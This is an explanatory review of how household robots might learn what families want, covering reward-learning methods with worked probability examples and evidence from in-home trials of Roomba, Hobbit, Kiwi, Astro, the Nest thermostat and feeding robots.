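The evidence from homes for this approach is indirect. The reminder robot had different instructions for different family members, but the families and researchers wrote those instructions in advance. The simulation by Kim and colleagues involved no real people or homes.

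### Representative rewards

Kim and colleagues propose a middle way, with one reward function for each group of people with similar preferences. Their software first learns a general description of the robot's movements from everyone's clips, ignoring the labels. It then assigns each person to the group whose reward function best explains their labels, and updates each group's function using its members' labels. It repeats these two steps. Labels from outside the group also count a little, which stops a small group's function from depending too heavily on a few labels.

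The researchers compared dividing users into two, three or five groups with using a separate model for each user and with using a single model for everybody. They measured the average satisfaction of all 30 users, the satisfaction of the worst-off 30%, and a combined measure that penalises inequality. With accurate labels, three or five groups beat the alternatives on all three measures in all four simulated settings. The advantage largely remained when they altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human mistakes.

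A company using this method would need to check only a few versions of the robot's behaviour for safety, and it could match a new user to a group after relatively few answers. This quick matching might also help a family when a grandparent moves in.

Real preferences may not fall into such groups. The scripted users differed only in how they weighted three qualities, including stability and energy efficiency, whereas a real family may disagree about something no other household has considered. Grouping also doesn't resolve the shared bedtime. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

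### Weighing people's reasons

Civit and colleagues' method uses the reasons people in a household often give for what they want. Each reason has a strength between 0 and 1 and supports or attacks one of the options. In their frailty assessment example, the robot must decide whether to repeat tests that go wrong. The carer wants to repeat them and gives two reasons, but the patient is short of time and doesn't want to.

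Every reason and both options start at 0.5. The software adds the strengths of the reasons for repeating and subtracts the strength of the reason against, which gives E = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. When E is positive, the option's strength rises to:

0.5 + 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²) = 0.6

The strength of not repeating falls by the same amount, to 0.4, so the robot will repeat the tests. Then the patient loses their balance. The robot adds a reason of its own, the risk of a fall, with a strength of 0.6. E is now −0.1, so the strength of repeating falls to 0.495, the strength of not repeating rises to 0.505, and the robot decides not to repeat the tests.

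Unlike a vote, this method can respond to new information immediately, without retraining. It can also show people which reason changed the result. A child who asks for a later reminder because of unfinished homework could get one that evening without the robot concluding that 9 pm is always better.

However, two reasons beat one reason of equal strength, so an articulate parent could win by listing more reasons, much as people gain an advantage by answering more often. Designers could give more strength to some people's reasons, such as those of a carer who knows more about health, but Civit and colleagues warn that this could favour carers at the expense of the patient's autonomy. In the example, a difference of 0.01 decided the outcome, so small changes to the starting strengths could reverse it.

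The researchers calculated the outcome for all 262,144 combinations of reasons in the case where the carer wants to repeat a test and the patient doesn't. The robot sided with the patient in 83% of them, mainly because of the fall risk. Without the reasons related to falls, it sided with the patient in about 50% and the carer in 39%, and the rest were ties. These calculations don't show whether either person would accept the robot's decisions. Patients and health professionals helped to prepare the reasons in advance, whereas a household robot would have to extract them from ordinary conversation. The method has not been tested in homes, and the paper covers only a single session with each patient.

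### Rules of authority

A household could also decide in advance whose preference wins. *Designing for Caregiving* (2022) proposes that a robot in a community for older people interrupt its schedule when a carer gives it an urgent task. If a resident's request conflicts with their prescribed care, the robot could ask the carer what to do. All the carers interviewed for *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) wanted some supervision of the robot, but they also thought that residents should be able to make requests.

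Some systems follow an unstated rule about whose preferences take priority. In *COMMET*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that has to put an apple in a sink where somebody is washing their hands. It could wait, find another sink, ask its user for instructions or tell the person to leave. The user chooses responses to 20 example conflicts in advance, and a language model uses them to predict what the user would want. If the user is in a hurry, according to the paper, the best response is to tell the person at the sink to leave, and that person has no say in the decision. Li and colleagues found that the system detected conflicts with up to 87% accuracy, but they did not test it in homes.

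Giving some household members authority over others has advantages. Parents are responsible for young children, and most people would want a robot to follow the parents' choice of bedtime for a six-year-old. A clear rule about who decides is also easier to understand and challenge than one the robot picks up from whoever answers its questions most often. But if an older adult needs help with a robot in their own home, that doesn't give their daughter the right to decide when it may enter the bedroom.

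This approach is also the closest to what researchers have tried in the field. The reminder robot mostly carried out rules that parents wanted for their children, and relatives controlled the telepresence robots in care homes. The people in charge were generally pleased. The complaints and evasion came mostly from people with less control, and a robot that listened only to its main user would be least likely to learn their views.

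Even when everyone agrees on a rule, the robot may not follow it. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten AI models used in robotics on 8,707 artificial household scenes, each with several reasonable actions. Left to choose, the models tended to put safety and people's routines ahead of privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with these tendencies, the models chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. A family could agree that a grandmother's privacy comes first and tell the robot so, and the robot might still check on her in the bathroom.

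## What do workarounds and abandoned robots say about preferences?

People who dislike what a robot does can correct it, change its settings or complain, but often they do something else. The boy with the reminder robot, for example, may have taken his iPad upstairs to avoid it. A workaround is something people do to get a result despite the robot, or to avoid what it does, instead of changing its settings. Non-use means refusing a robot or no longer using it. A robot could try to learn from both, but the same act can have several causes, and the robot's sensors may not record the relevant one.

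### Rearranged rooms and restricted robots

The nine Swiss households with a Roomba made many changes to their homes, mostly in the first two weeks. Children lifted a bathroom carpet and chairs out of the robot's way. They also built walls from furniture and other objects to keep the robot in or out of places, though they soon stopped. Some Roombas come with infrared barriers for this purpose, but some participants had trouble using them. The table lists other examples Fink and colleagues recorded, each with a wrong conclusion a robot could draw from it.

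| What people did | Their reason | What a robot might wrongly learn |
|---|---|---|
| A man living alone put his coffee table on the sofa and moved his chairs before each run | The robot had been getting stuck | He likes an empty floor |
| A 71-year-old woman used the robot only in the kitchen | She feared it would mark her Persian carpets | Her other rooms don't need cleaning |
| Another woman tried it once in her painting room and then kept it out | It disturbed the mood of the room | The painting room is always clean |
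| Several households ran it while they were out | The noise annoyed them | They want clean floors at midday |
| Some people avoided running it while they were out | They wanted to keep an eye on it | They don't mind the noise |
| People hardly ever used it in the bathroom | They feared that wet spots would damage it | Bathroom floors matter least |

The cleaning diaries show how large the bathroom mistake could be. People used the Roomba in the kitchen in 35% of its recorded runs and in the bathroom in 2%. A robot that treated each run as a choice of room would estimate that cleaning the kitchen had the higher reward by ln(35/2), or about 2.86. But the same people did 35% of their ordinary vacuuming in the bathroom and 17% in the kitchen, which by the same calculation gives the bathroom the higher reward by about 0.72. Where people ran the Roomba mostly reflects what they thought would happen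 to it there.

The same obstacle could also be a nuisance in one home and useful in another. Two households had door sills that the robot couldn't cross. One found the robot less useful as a result, while the woman with the painting room liked the sill because it kept the robot in the kitchen.

One advantage of workarounds as evidence is that they take effort. The man with the coffee table moved his furniture for six months, so having the robot clean must have been worth the trouble to him. A tap on a screen would have been much weaker evidence. However, his effort doesn't show what he valued about the robot. He was happy not to vacuum by hand any more, but coworkers who had rarely talked to him also started asking about the robot, and he invited some of them home to see it. Fink and colleagues report that this encouraged him to keep using it.

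People welcomed some of the changes for their own sake, so a robot that treated every rearrangement as a burden on the household would sometimes be wrong. One family bought covers for cables that had long annoyed the mother. The 71-year-old woman felt sorry for the robot when it kept bumping into a stack of magazines that had been in her living room for more than two years, so she moved them, and afterwards she was glad to have the space.

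### The lifted rug

A robot can use later events to choose between explanations. Suppose a family lifts a rug before the robot starts cleaning. They may like bare floors, or the robot may get stuck on the rug. The robot initially considers these equally likely. After the run, somebody puts the rug back. Assume that a family would do this with probability 0.9 if the robot gets stuck and 0.2 if they like bare floors. Bayes' rule then gives:

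P(robot gets stuck, given that the rug is back) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%

That is a useful gain from one observation, but it depends on which explanations are considered. The woman with the Persian carpets suggests a third, that the family is afraid the robot will damage the rug. A family with that fear would also put the rug back with probability 0.9. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the observation leaves only a 45% probability that the robot gets stuck, with 45% for fear of damage and 10% for a liking for bare floors.

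Watching the rug go back every day would never show which of the first two explanations is right, although they require different behaviour from the robot. If a later model can cross rugs, a family whose old robot got stuck would probably be happy for the new one to cross theirs, but a family worried about damage would want it to stay off.

The robot could also become overconfident by counting the same habit repeatedly. Suppose the family put the rug back on five days. If the robot treated each day as independent evidence in the original two-explanation case, the odds in favour of getting stuck would rise to 4.5⁵, or about 1,845 to 1. But a family with a routine puts the rug back each day for the same reason, so the last four days add little evidence to the first.

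### Why people refuse or abandon robots

De Graaf and colleagues studied 70 robots placed in people's homes and the reasons people gave for refusing or abandoning them. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, and has to meet a need for them to keep using it. When someone stops using a robot is therefore a clue to why they stopped. People who give up in the first week are more likely to have found the robot dull or awkward, while by the fifth month the more likely reason is that they had little for it to do.

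This seems to conflict with the preference for the rabbit-shaped robot's companionship among the few people still being interviewed at six months. Dropouts may explain the difference, since de Graaf and colleagues observed that the remaining participants were more positive about the robot's benefits once those who rejected it had left. A company that studied only its current users would miss the reasons people leave, which can differ from the reasons others stay.

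People also leave studies for reasons other than abandoning their robot, so the fall in the number of interviewees doesn't show how many robots were abandoned. The Swiss study has clearer figures but covers far fewer homes. Six of its nine households, including the two that stopped using the Roomba, did not find it useful, because they didn't feel that their home was cleaner or that they had saved time.

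Neither of those two households had necessarily stopped caring about clean floors. One family vacuumed almost every day. They wanted to run the Roomba downstairs at night, but it woke the parents, so they tried starting it before they went out. After a few attempts they gave up on it. The man who moved his coffee table ran his Roomba daily, but he had previously vacuumed only about once a month, when his phone reminded him. Software that judged how much people value cleanliness by how much they use the robot would wrongly rank him above the family.

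It can even be unclear whether somebody has stopped using a robot. Fink and colleagues class the 71-year-old woman as an occasional user, but also write that she stopped using her Roomba completely after about three months. She was still fond of it, and before going on holiday she phoned the researchers to ask whether a neighbour should have it so that it would not lack attention.

All four households classed as occasional users said they wouldn't buy a Roomba, but all of them wanted to keep the one they had. These answers are consistent because the alternatives differ. Buying a robot means giving up something else the money could buy, while keeping a free one only takes up floor space. Deciding whether to use it is a third choice, where the alternative is a broom.

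### What people did with Hobbit

Users in the trials of Hobbit, a wheeled robot with one arm, chose what to do with it, whereas in many home trials researchers decide this in advance. Hobbit could pick up objects from the floor, find things, give reminders, lead exercises, play music and call for help. Eighteen older people in Sweden, Austria and Greece had it at home for a total of 371 days, or about three weeks each. In *Implications of Doing Research on Socially Assistive Robots in Real Homes*, Frennert, Eftring and Östlund (2017) followed more closely the seven Swedish participants, who were all women aged 76 to 90 living alone.

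Vincze and Bajones report in *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes* that users most wanted a robot that made them feel safe, then one that helped with things that were becoming difficult, and then one that encouraged them to stay active. The users did not want a companion to replace human contact. The paper does not report how often people chose each function, so it is hard to tell whether what people used the robot for matched these priorities.

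In earlier surveys, people said they wanted a robot to clean bathrooms, kitchens, toilets and windows. Hobbit couldn't do any of this, and choices are evidence only about the options people have, so no amount of free use could have revealed that wish. Some options were also missing in particular homes. Hobbit was 56 centimetres wide, and some doorways, especially in Sweden, were only 70 centimetres wide. If it couldn't get through a bedroom door, the log would look the same as if the resident had wanted it kept out.

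People can value a function without getting much use from it. Hobbit's arm worked only about half the time, which users found unacceptable. Yet in a study of what they would pay for, more than half wanted an arm even if it cost as much as the basic robot, about €3,000. If users had stopped asking Hobbit to pick things up, a robot learning from its log could have inferred that they didn't mind objects on the floor.

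Only one user ended a trial early. The robot had twice left its charging dock with no apparent reason or explanation, and after the second time the user no longer felt safe. Another user complained, "I do not always understand what it is doing." Vincze and Bajones found that people accepted occasional failures if the robot reported them, and were generally willing to help. A learner that considered only the robot's tasks, such as music or reminders, would have missed why the first user stopped, because the unexplained movement happened between tasks.

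Frennert and colleagues argue that there is no point in continuing a long trial without repairing technical faults, because the faults change how people use the robot and what role they give it. This is also good advice for preference learning, because after a month with a robot whose arm is broken, a person's habits are partly adaptations to the fault.

### Silence

A robot could be wrong to treat a lack of complaints as satisfaction, because the residents may have given up on it or it may not have run. In three Swiss homes, the living room had no suitable socket, and in two of these, the sockets were too high for the charging dock's cable to reach the floor. The robot's battery could realistically have been flat in those homes.

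Suppose three explanations for a week without complaints are equally likely at first: the household is satisfied, the household is resigned, or the robot hasn't run. Satisfied and resigned households each go a week without complaining with probability 0.9, and a household whose robot hasn't run doesn't complain about the cleaning. The robot checks its log and finds that it did run. Its camera then shows someone sweeping the kitchen soon after the robot finishes, which a satisfied household does with probability 0.2 and a resigned one with 0.7.

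| Evidence so far | Satisfied | Resigned | Did not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| No complaint for a week | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| The log shows that it ran | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Someone sweeps afterwards | 22% | 78% | 0% |

Silence barely changes the probability of resignation. The log and the sweeping are more informative, but how much the sweeping matters depends on how often satisfied households are assumed to sweep. Five of the nine Swiss households kept a broom or dustpan in the kitchen for quick cleaning, including one that had made the Roomba part of its routine. If satisfied households sweep with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, the probability of resignation drops from 78% to 54%.

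Hobbit's designers treated silence as a possible emergency. Every three hours the robot patrolled the home and asked whether the user was there. If it got no answer, it phoned relatives or neighbours. The user might have fallen, but might also have been out, asleep or unable to hear, and one of the Swedish participants had severe hearing problems. Phoning was sensible because one of the explanations was an emergency, but few people would want a robot vacuum to phone a relative because nobody had complained about its cleaning.

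Switching a robot off is also ambiguous, though Jeon and colleagues treat it as a sign of low reward. Some owners of the rabbit-shaped robot switched it off when they left the house, and others moved or silenced it at bedtime. A robot that recorded the time but not whether anyone was home could wrongly infer that its owner disliked the 8:30 news.

### When no available reward fits

The calculations so far assume that the robot's list of possible explanations includes the true one. When it doesn't, the robot's model is misspecified, and the robot can sometimes detect this by checking how well its best available reward function explains what people do.

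Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's model of people's preferences has only one feature, the amount of dirt in a room. On 12 afternoons, a parent carries the robot to the kitchen because a baby is asleep at the other end of the flat. Of the flat's four rooms, the kitchen is the dirtiest on three afternoons, the second dirtiest on three, the third dirtiest on three and the cleanest on three.

Suppose someone who cared about dirt would choose the dirtiest room with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. The parent's 12 choices would then have a probability of 0.7³ × 0.1⁹, or about 3.4 in 10 billion. Someone choosing rooms at random would make the same choices with probability 0.25¹², which is about 174 times higher. Assuming that the parent prefers the cleanest room fits the choices no better, since the kitchen was the cleanest room as often as it was the dirtiest.

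Bobu and colleagues use a similar method, which lowers beta when no available reward explains a correction well. Both methods need repeated evidence. A robot that considered the two explanations equally likely at first would, after one afternoon when the kitchen was not the dirtiest room, still assign a 29% probability to the parent caring about dirt.

A low beta could also mean that the parent really does choose at random. To tell, we can check whether the choices depend on something the reward function leaves out. If the robot also records the room and the hour, it can test the hypothesis that the parent chooses the kitchen in the afternoon with probability 0.9. Under that hypothesis, the 12 choices have a probability of about 28%, millions of times higher than under random choice. The robot still wouldn't know about the baby, so it would stay in the kitchen even on afternoons when the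 baby was at its grandparents'.

Doubting corrections also has a drawback. A robot that ignores corrections it can't explain avoids learning something false, but the parent has to carry it to the kitchen again the next day and feels that it doesn't listen.

### What recent work on corrections adds

A reward function can also fail because it combines its features in the wrong way. Wang and Fitzgerald compared a weighted sum of features with a small neural network that used the same features. They used each to infer where a person wanted a robot arm to put an object from the person's corrections to its movement. In one version, which compared the corrected and planned paths moment by moment, the error was 1.57 with the weighted sum and 0.07 with the network, where zero is perfect.

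The same problem could easily arise in a home. A weighted sum of "noise" and "someone is asleep" subtracts the same amount for noise whether or not anyone is asleep. To learn that noise matters mainly during naps, the robot needs either a feature that combines the two or a more flexible function. However, Wang and Fitzgerald trained and tested their models on tasks where they knew the object's correct position, and a family has no known correct answers for the robot to check itself against.

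Their work also makes more use of timing. They tested whether a person's opinion of the robot falls steadily before the person steps in, or rises to a peak and then drops. Assuming a steady fall predicted the time of the correction better, with an average error of about 0.94 seconds, against 1.11 for the peak. Comparing each moment only with the next one also worked better than ranking all the moments before the correction. The method did about as well on people whose corrections were not used in training, which is encouraging for a robot that arrives in a new home with little data.

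But the people in this experiment were supervising an arm as it picked up and placed objects, and they could pause it at any time. At home, people may interrupt a robot for other reasons. A third of the Roomba runs with usable records lasted 15 minutes or less, because people tended to stop the robot before it finished. Some may have been annoyed by the noise, but others may have stopped it because the crumbs were gone. Those people may have been happiest with its work just before they stopped it.

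Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot. They leave for future work whether a robot that learned this way would need fewer corrections. Even if it received fewer corrections in a home, the result would be hard to interpret, because people can also correct a robot less when they have adapted to it.

### When people adapt to the robot

For comparison, Wang and Fitzgerald adapted an existing method called MILE, which has an explicit threshold for stepping in. The person compares the behaviour they would prefer with what they expect from the robot, and becomes likely to intervene when the gap between the two values exceeds the threshold:

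P(person intervenes) = Φ((gap − threshold) / noise)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%. Suppose the gap is 2, the noise is 1 and a new owner's threshold is 1. The owner corrects the robot 84% of the time. Six months later, the owner is tired of correcting it, and their threshold has risen to 3. They now correct it only 16% of the time, although the robot is no better and they still want the same things.

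If the robot assumes that the threshold is still 1, it will conclude that the gap has shrunk from 2 to 0 and that it now does exactly what the owner wants. The robot can estimate the threshold instead of fixing it, as the adapted method does. But how often someone intervenes in one kind of behaviour depends only on the gap minus the threshold, so the robot needs other evidence to tell the gap and the threshold apart.

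People's opinions of a robot may adapt along with their behaviour. De Graaf and colleagues' account of how people accept technology draws on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people are uncomfortable when their attitudes and actions conflict. Someone who uses a robot they think little of can either stop using it or start thinking better of it. The account also cites research in which people became more willing to overlook a device's shortcomings as they got used to it. People who had adapted in this way would also give a favourable answer if asked directly, and they might mean it.

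Preventive workarounds remove evidence before the robot can collect it. In the first days, the man with the coffee table often came home to find his Roomba stuck, and each time he fixed the cause. After a week his flat was safe for it. From then on, a learning robot would have recorded successful runs, with nothing in them to teach it to avoid chair legs. In the Hobbit trials, the researchers themselves put rubber ramps over door thresholds and sometimes taped them down. Users would not want the tape in a permanent installation, but the robot would have recorded only that it had crossed the threshold.

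Adaptation can defeat the test for misspecification in the same way. Suppose the parent with the sleeping baby gets tired of carrying the robot vacuum and shuts it in the kitchen every afternoon. The robot can now clean only that room, so every reward function, right or wrong, predicts with certainty that it will clean the kitchen. The data no longer contain the mismatch that could have exposed the missing feature.

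## What happened when robots learned from people in their homes?

The Roombas in the Swiss homes could not learn what their owners wanted. A few other systems adapted while people lived with them, but most learned something narrower than the household's preferences.

### A robot that learned from children's mistakes

In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (2019), Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues placed a small robot called Kiwi in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven. Kiwi told the children it was a space explorer and needed their help to get home. They helped by playing maths games on a tablet, such as dragging five moon rocks into a box. Families could switch the robot on whenever they liked, and it stayed in each home for 41 days on average.

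There were ten games, each with five levels of difficulty. The robot used reinforcement learning, which means trying different actions and gradually favouring those that earn the most reward, to choose the level. If c is the level, the reward for each game was:

- **+c** if the child made five mistakes or fewer
- **−c** if the child made more than five

The robot therefore received +4 when a child made five mistakes at level 4, but −4 if the child made six. It received only +1 for a perfect game at level 1.

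If a child stays within the limit with probability p, the expected reward is c × p − c × (1 − p), or c × (2p − 1). The table applies this formula to an imaginary child.

| Level | Chance of five mistakes or fewer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 60% | 1.0 |

The robot would learn to choose level 3, the hardest level this child can manage reliably. The formula measures the child's skill, not which level they prefer, so a child who would be happier at level 2 could get it only by making more mistakes. If a bored child made careless mistakes, the robot would choose easier games, which would probably bore them more.

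The robot could earn a high reward without satisfying the child. One of the oldest children played at the highest level and made few mistakes, so the robot's reward must have been close to its maximum of 5. But even the hardest games were too easy for this child, who gave the lowest ratings in the study for how well the robot adapted.

The researchers measured engagement separately from the reward, by watching recordings of seven children and noting when they paid full attention, responded immediately to the robot or asked someone in the room for help. On average the children were engaged 65% of the time, with no upward or downward trend over the month. This is encouraging, given how quickly interest in other robots has faded, but it covers only what happened during sessions, so it wouldn't show whether children played less often.

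Children whose robots settled on easier levels were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that these children had to play many games that were too hard before the robot adapted. It adapted slowly because it kept a separate estimate for each of the 50 combinations of game and level. The estimates began to stabilize only after more than 100 games, or about two attempts per combination, which took around ten sessions. The robot also learned how much help to give, from restating the goal to telling the child exactly how many more objects to drag. That took only 25 to 50 mistakes and requests for help.

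The children's scores rose by about seven points on each of two parts of a standardised maths test. However, every child was also in full-time education and therapy, and the study had no comparison group. The children improved whether or not the robot found the right level for them, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to the robot's adaptation.

### Where should Astro wait?

Amazon's Astro is a wheeled robot with a screen and a pet-like manner. Its Hangout feature keeps it near people so that it can offer company and be ready to help. *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to be near people*, by Lee, Atrash and colleagues, describes how Amazon developed this feature.

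The first version counted how often people had used Astro in each room at each hour. Every 30 minutes, Astro went to the room with the highest count for that time of day. But waiting in a room led people to use Astro more there, which raised that room's count further, so Astro ended up in the same one or two rooms. Customers liked having it nearby but said it sometimes waited in empty rooms.

More data would have made this worse. Suppose a family would be equally happy to have the robot in the kitchen or the living room at 8 am, but happens to use it in the kitchen first. From then on the robot goes to the kitchen at 8 every morning, and after a month the log contains 30 mornings of kitchen use. The log looks like evidence of a strong preference, although the family never had the robot in the living room at that hour.

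The team then tried a prototype that ignored past use and searched from room to room until it found someone. Customers liked company, but they found the robot's constant driving around the house disruptive and excessive.

The second version chose rooms at random, with a higher chance for rooms where people had used the robot more:

P(room) = (1 − ε) × (uses in this room / uses in all rooms) + ε / number of rooms

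The number ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much the robot explores. Suppose people have used the robot eight times in the kitchen, twice in the living room and never in the other three rooms. With ε at 0.2, the robot picks the kitchen 68% of the time, the living room 20% and each of the others 4%. The first version would have picked the kitchen every time. The new version also stayed where it was if it had recently seen someone, turned its head to look for people, and gave up after visiting three rooms.

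Lee and colleagues tested the two versions in the homes of Amazon employees who worked on Astro. Participants lived with the old version for at least seven days, then with the new one for at least seven more. The team recruited 12 people, but because of dropouts and technical problems, it had behavioural data from only five and ratings from six. With the old version, the robot detected people during 11% of the hours when participants were at home (36 of 314), compared with 18% with the new one (54 of 302). The share rose in all five homes, and participants were more satisfied with the new version.

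It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from learning. A robot that turns its head to look around will detect more people even if it waits in the same rooms. Participants agreed that the new version was more often in rooms with people, so the head movements probably don't explain everything. But the robot could have achieved that by staying put after seeing someone, without any record of past use. The order of testing could also have mattered, because everyone tried the old version first. The researchers say they wanted to know whether the whole update beat the existing product, not what each change contributed. They did not compare the new version with a robot that picked rooms completely at random.

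The use counts also combined everyone in the household, and the six homes that provided ratings each had two to four people. Lee and colleagues list "Who should the robot be with?" among seven decisions the robot has to make, but they did not test different answers to it. They consider direct instructions, such as telling the robot never to wait in the office, the most reliable evidence of what people want. The study tested learning from use and reacting to people's presence, but not learning from instructions.

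### A thermostat that learned from adjustments

The Nest thermostat isn't a robot, but it tried to infer what households wanted for much longer than either of these studies lasted. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 US households that had installed one. Ten households also kept diaries for three weeks, and a few had used the thermostat for nine months by the end of the study.

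The Nest thermostat learned a schedule from people's changes to the temperature over about a week, then kept revising it. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, it switched to an energy-saving temperature.

Nine participants said the Nest thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and eight said its learning did not work well. Many of the satisfied participants kept regular hours or liked a constant temperature. People who adjusted the temperature to suit changing circumstances had more trouble. One man was happy with his Nest in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had visited and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her, and the Nest learned to do this every day. "It makes assumptions, and I don't like the assumptions," he said. The thermostat had treated an adjustment for a visitor as a lasting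 change in what the household wanted.

The thermostat also learned from changes people made only because it was new. Another man changed the temperature constantly during the first week because it was fun, and found the resulting schedule "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Maxime Veron, Nest's director of product marketing, later said that the thermostat was most responsive in its first three to four days, which is also when its owners are most likely to be playing with it.

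By limiting his adjustments, this man chose what the thermostat would learn from. Other people also changed their behaviour to manage their thermostats. When one participant's Nest wrongly registered him as out, he turned off the feature responsible, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A system that learned from movement around the home would have recorded those walks as part of his routine.

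One participant wrote the thermostat's schedule himself to keep his family from influencing it. He thought they set the temperature too high or too low and forgot to change it before going out. His family may have disagreed, but in 15 of the 19 households Yang and Newman interviewed only the person in charge of the thermostat. Of the 19 people in charge, 18 were men. The study is therefore much better evidence about the person who installed the device than about the rest of the household.

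It was also unclear what the Nest should have learned. Many participants had bought it to save energy, but they tended to adjust it for comfort. Someone who wakes up cold and turns up the heating from bed shows that they want to be warmer, but not how much they would pay for the extra heat. A schedule that reproduced such adjustments perfectly could still raise the heating bill. Several participants said they put comfort first, and many could not tell whether the Nest had saved them any energy.

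Even years of data from an older thermostat might not have revealed what people wanted. One woman found her old one so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of raising the temperature. Software trained on those settings would have inferred that she liked the cold. With the Nest, she could easily adjust the temperature from her phone.

A longer field trial in Washington state, from summer 2013 to autumn 2015, also found that people changed their settings after getting a Nest, some upwards and some downwards. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports that the average home saved a significant amount of energy, but savings varied widely. These effects can't all be attributed to learning, because the Nest also made heating much easier to control and changed how heat pumps switched on and off.

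### Feeding and fetching robots in users' homes

Robots with arms could learn about many more household preferences than a thermostat, but researchers have placed relatively few of them in homes for repeated use, according to *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026). In one of these few deployments, the paper's own trial, users with quadriplegia controlled a mobile robot arm at home through a wearable device that reads muscle signals, including from parts of the body they could no longer move.

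Two earlier projects were similar. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, steered a robot for seven days using a motion sensor worn on his head. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) describes several week-long stays of a Stretch robot in the home of one person, who controlled it with a cursor and could customise the controls.

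These three projects tested ways of controlling a robot, not ways for it to learn what its user prefers. Their recordings could mislead a robot that learned from them as demonstrations. Someone steering an arm with their head may take a roundabout route because it is easier to steer, and a robot that copied the route would mistake an effect of the controls for the user's preference.

Some feeding robots let people change the robot's behaviour. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, which uses a language model to turn spoken or typed requests into new settings. Two people who had worked with its developers tried it at home over five days. They asked it to feed them faster, to stop talking and to dip a strawberry deeper into whipped cream. Both felt more in control of their meals than with their professional carers, although researchers had to step in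 18 times during six meals.

One of the two users wanted more ranch dressing on potato wedges and less on chicken. The robot had a single setting for dipping, so the user had to keep changing it between bites. This is a simple case of misspecification, which further requests could not have fixed. The same user set a 100-second countdown before the next bite, then found during a conversation that it was too short. FEAST could store such settings but could not predict what the user would want in a new situation. Its developers left prediction for future work.

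The same paper mentions another feeding robot, which researchers have tested in a home, offices and a cafeteria. It fed one man with a spinal cord injury ten meals at home over five days. Its software could learn from experience which of seven fork movements suited a piece of food, but this is knowledge about food rather than the man's preferences. He adjusted the robot's positions himself.

He had hoped to eat while he worked, but the robot needed too much of his attention. What he wanted seemed to change during the trial, as he came to think that eating was worth the attention. But he also said that if the researchers hadn't been waiting for him, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another. Researchers attended the meals with both feeding robots, so neither trial shows how people would use such a robot without researchers there.

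Researchers have mostly studied physical help and preference learning separately. For instance, Shankar and colleagues deliberately left feeding and complicated handovers out of their study of preferences.

### Learning short of an ordinary home

Other recent projects have better learning methods but weaker evidence about homes. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) plan to have carers of older adults teach tasks to a pair of robot arms over three visits to a research house at Georgia Tech. The carers will move the arms by hand, without advice from a robotics expert, and will define their own tasks on the last visit. The researchers will test whether training on the first visit improves later teaching. They have not yet reported results.

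The robot in this project will learn movements that complete a task. It will not estimate how much the carer values speed or caution, and the house isn't the carer's own. The study could still show whether people without technical training can teach a robot at all, as many methods assume they can.

Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) studied preferences more directly in *Coloring Between the Lines*. Their feeding robot first rules out unsafe or impossible plans, then chooses among the rest using what it has learned about the person. It expresses this knowledge as constraints, which a plan either meets or fails. For example, the robot's arm must not block the person's view by more than a learned amount.

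In an online test, 60 people imagined five meals, some alone and some with a friend or the television. For each meal, they compared the learning robot's choices with those of a robot that did not learn. They then described their ideal dip, how they would signal that they were ready for a bite, and whether the robot should talk, and judged from pictures whether the arm would block their view. From the second meal on, they significantly preferred the learning robot's choices. The robot that did not learn was a reasonable comparison because it used a language model to avoid silly combinations such as fries with peanut butter.

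Because the company and surroundings changed, this tested context better than asking about the same meal five times would have. But people judged meals they had only imagined, and real use can reveal unforeseen problems, as when the FEAST user's countdown proved too short during a real conversation. One participant did have the fifth meal with a physical robot, which moved the plate and a drink so they wouldn't block the person's view. Silver and colleagues also acknowledge that constraints don't suit every preference. Someone who wants the robot to be as fast as safety allows has no particular speed that counts as acceptable, so a numerical score would capture this preference better.

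Their simulations also reproduced Astro's problem. In one, a robot fetched books for a person in bed. A version that always acted on its best guess stuck to the first book and handover position that worked, so it never learned what else the person liked or could reach. The researchers' method did better by choosing options it was unsure about, as long as they were safe.

In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) used what people explored out of curiosity to learn their preferences. They asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps find lost objects. Participants could browse thousands of videos, sounds and head movements and try any that interested them. On average, they each tried 73 behaviours, at about nine seconds per choice. They also picked a favourite from three options about 15 times, which took 27 seconds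 each time.

The software learned features for a reward function on the assumption that the behaviours a person tried had something in common that the ignored ones lacked. A different group of 42 people then ranked behaviours, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a reward function for each person. In 13 of 15 comparisons, features that drew on the first group's exploration recovered the second group's preferences best.

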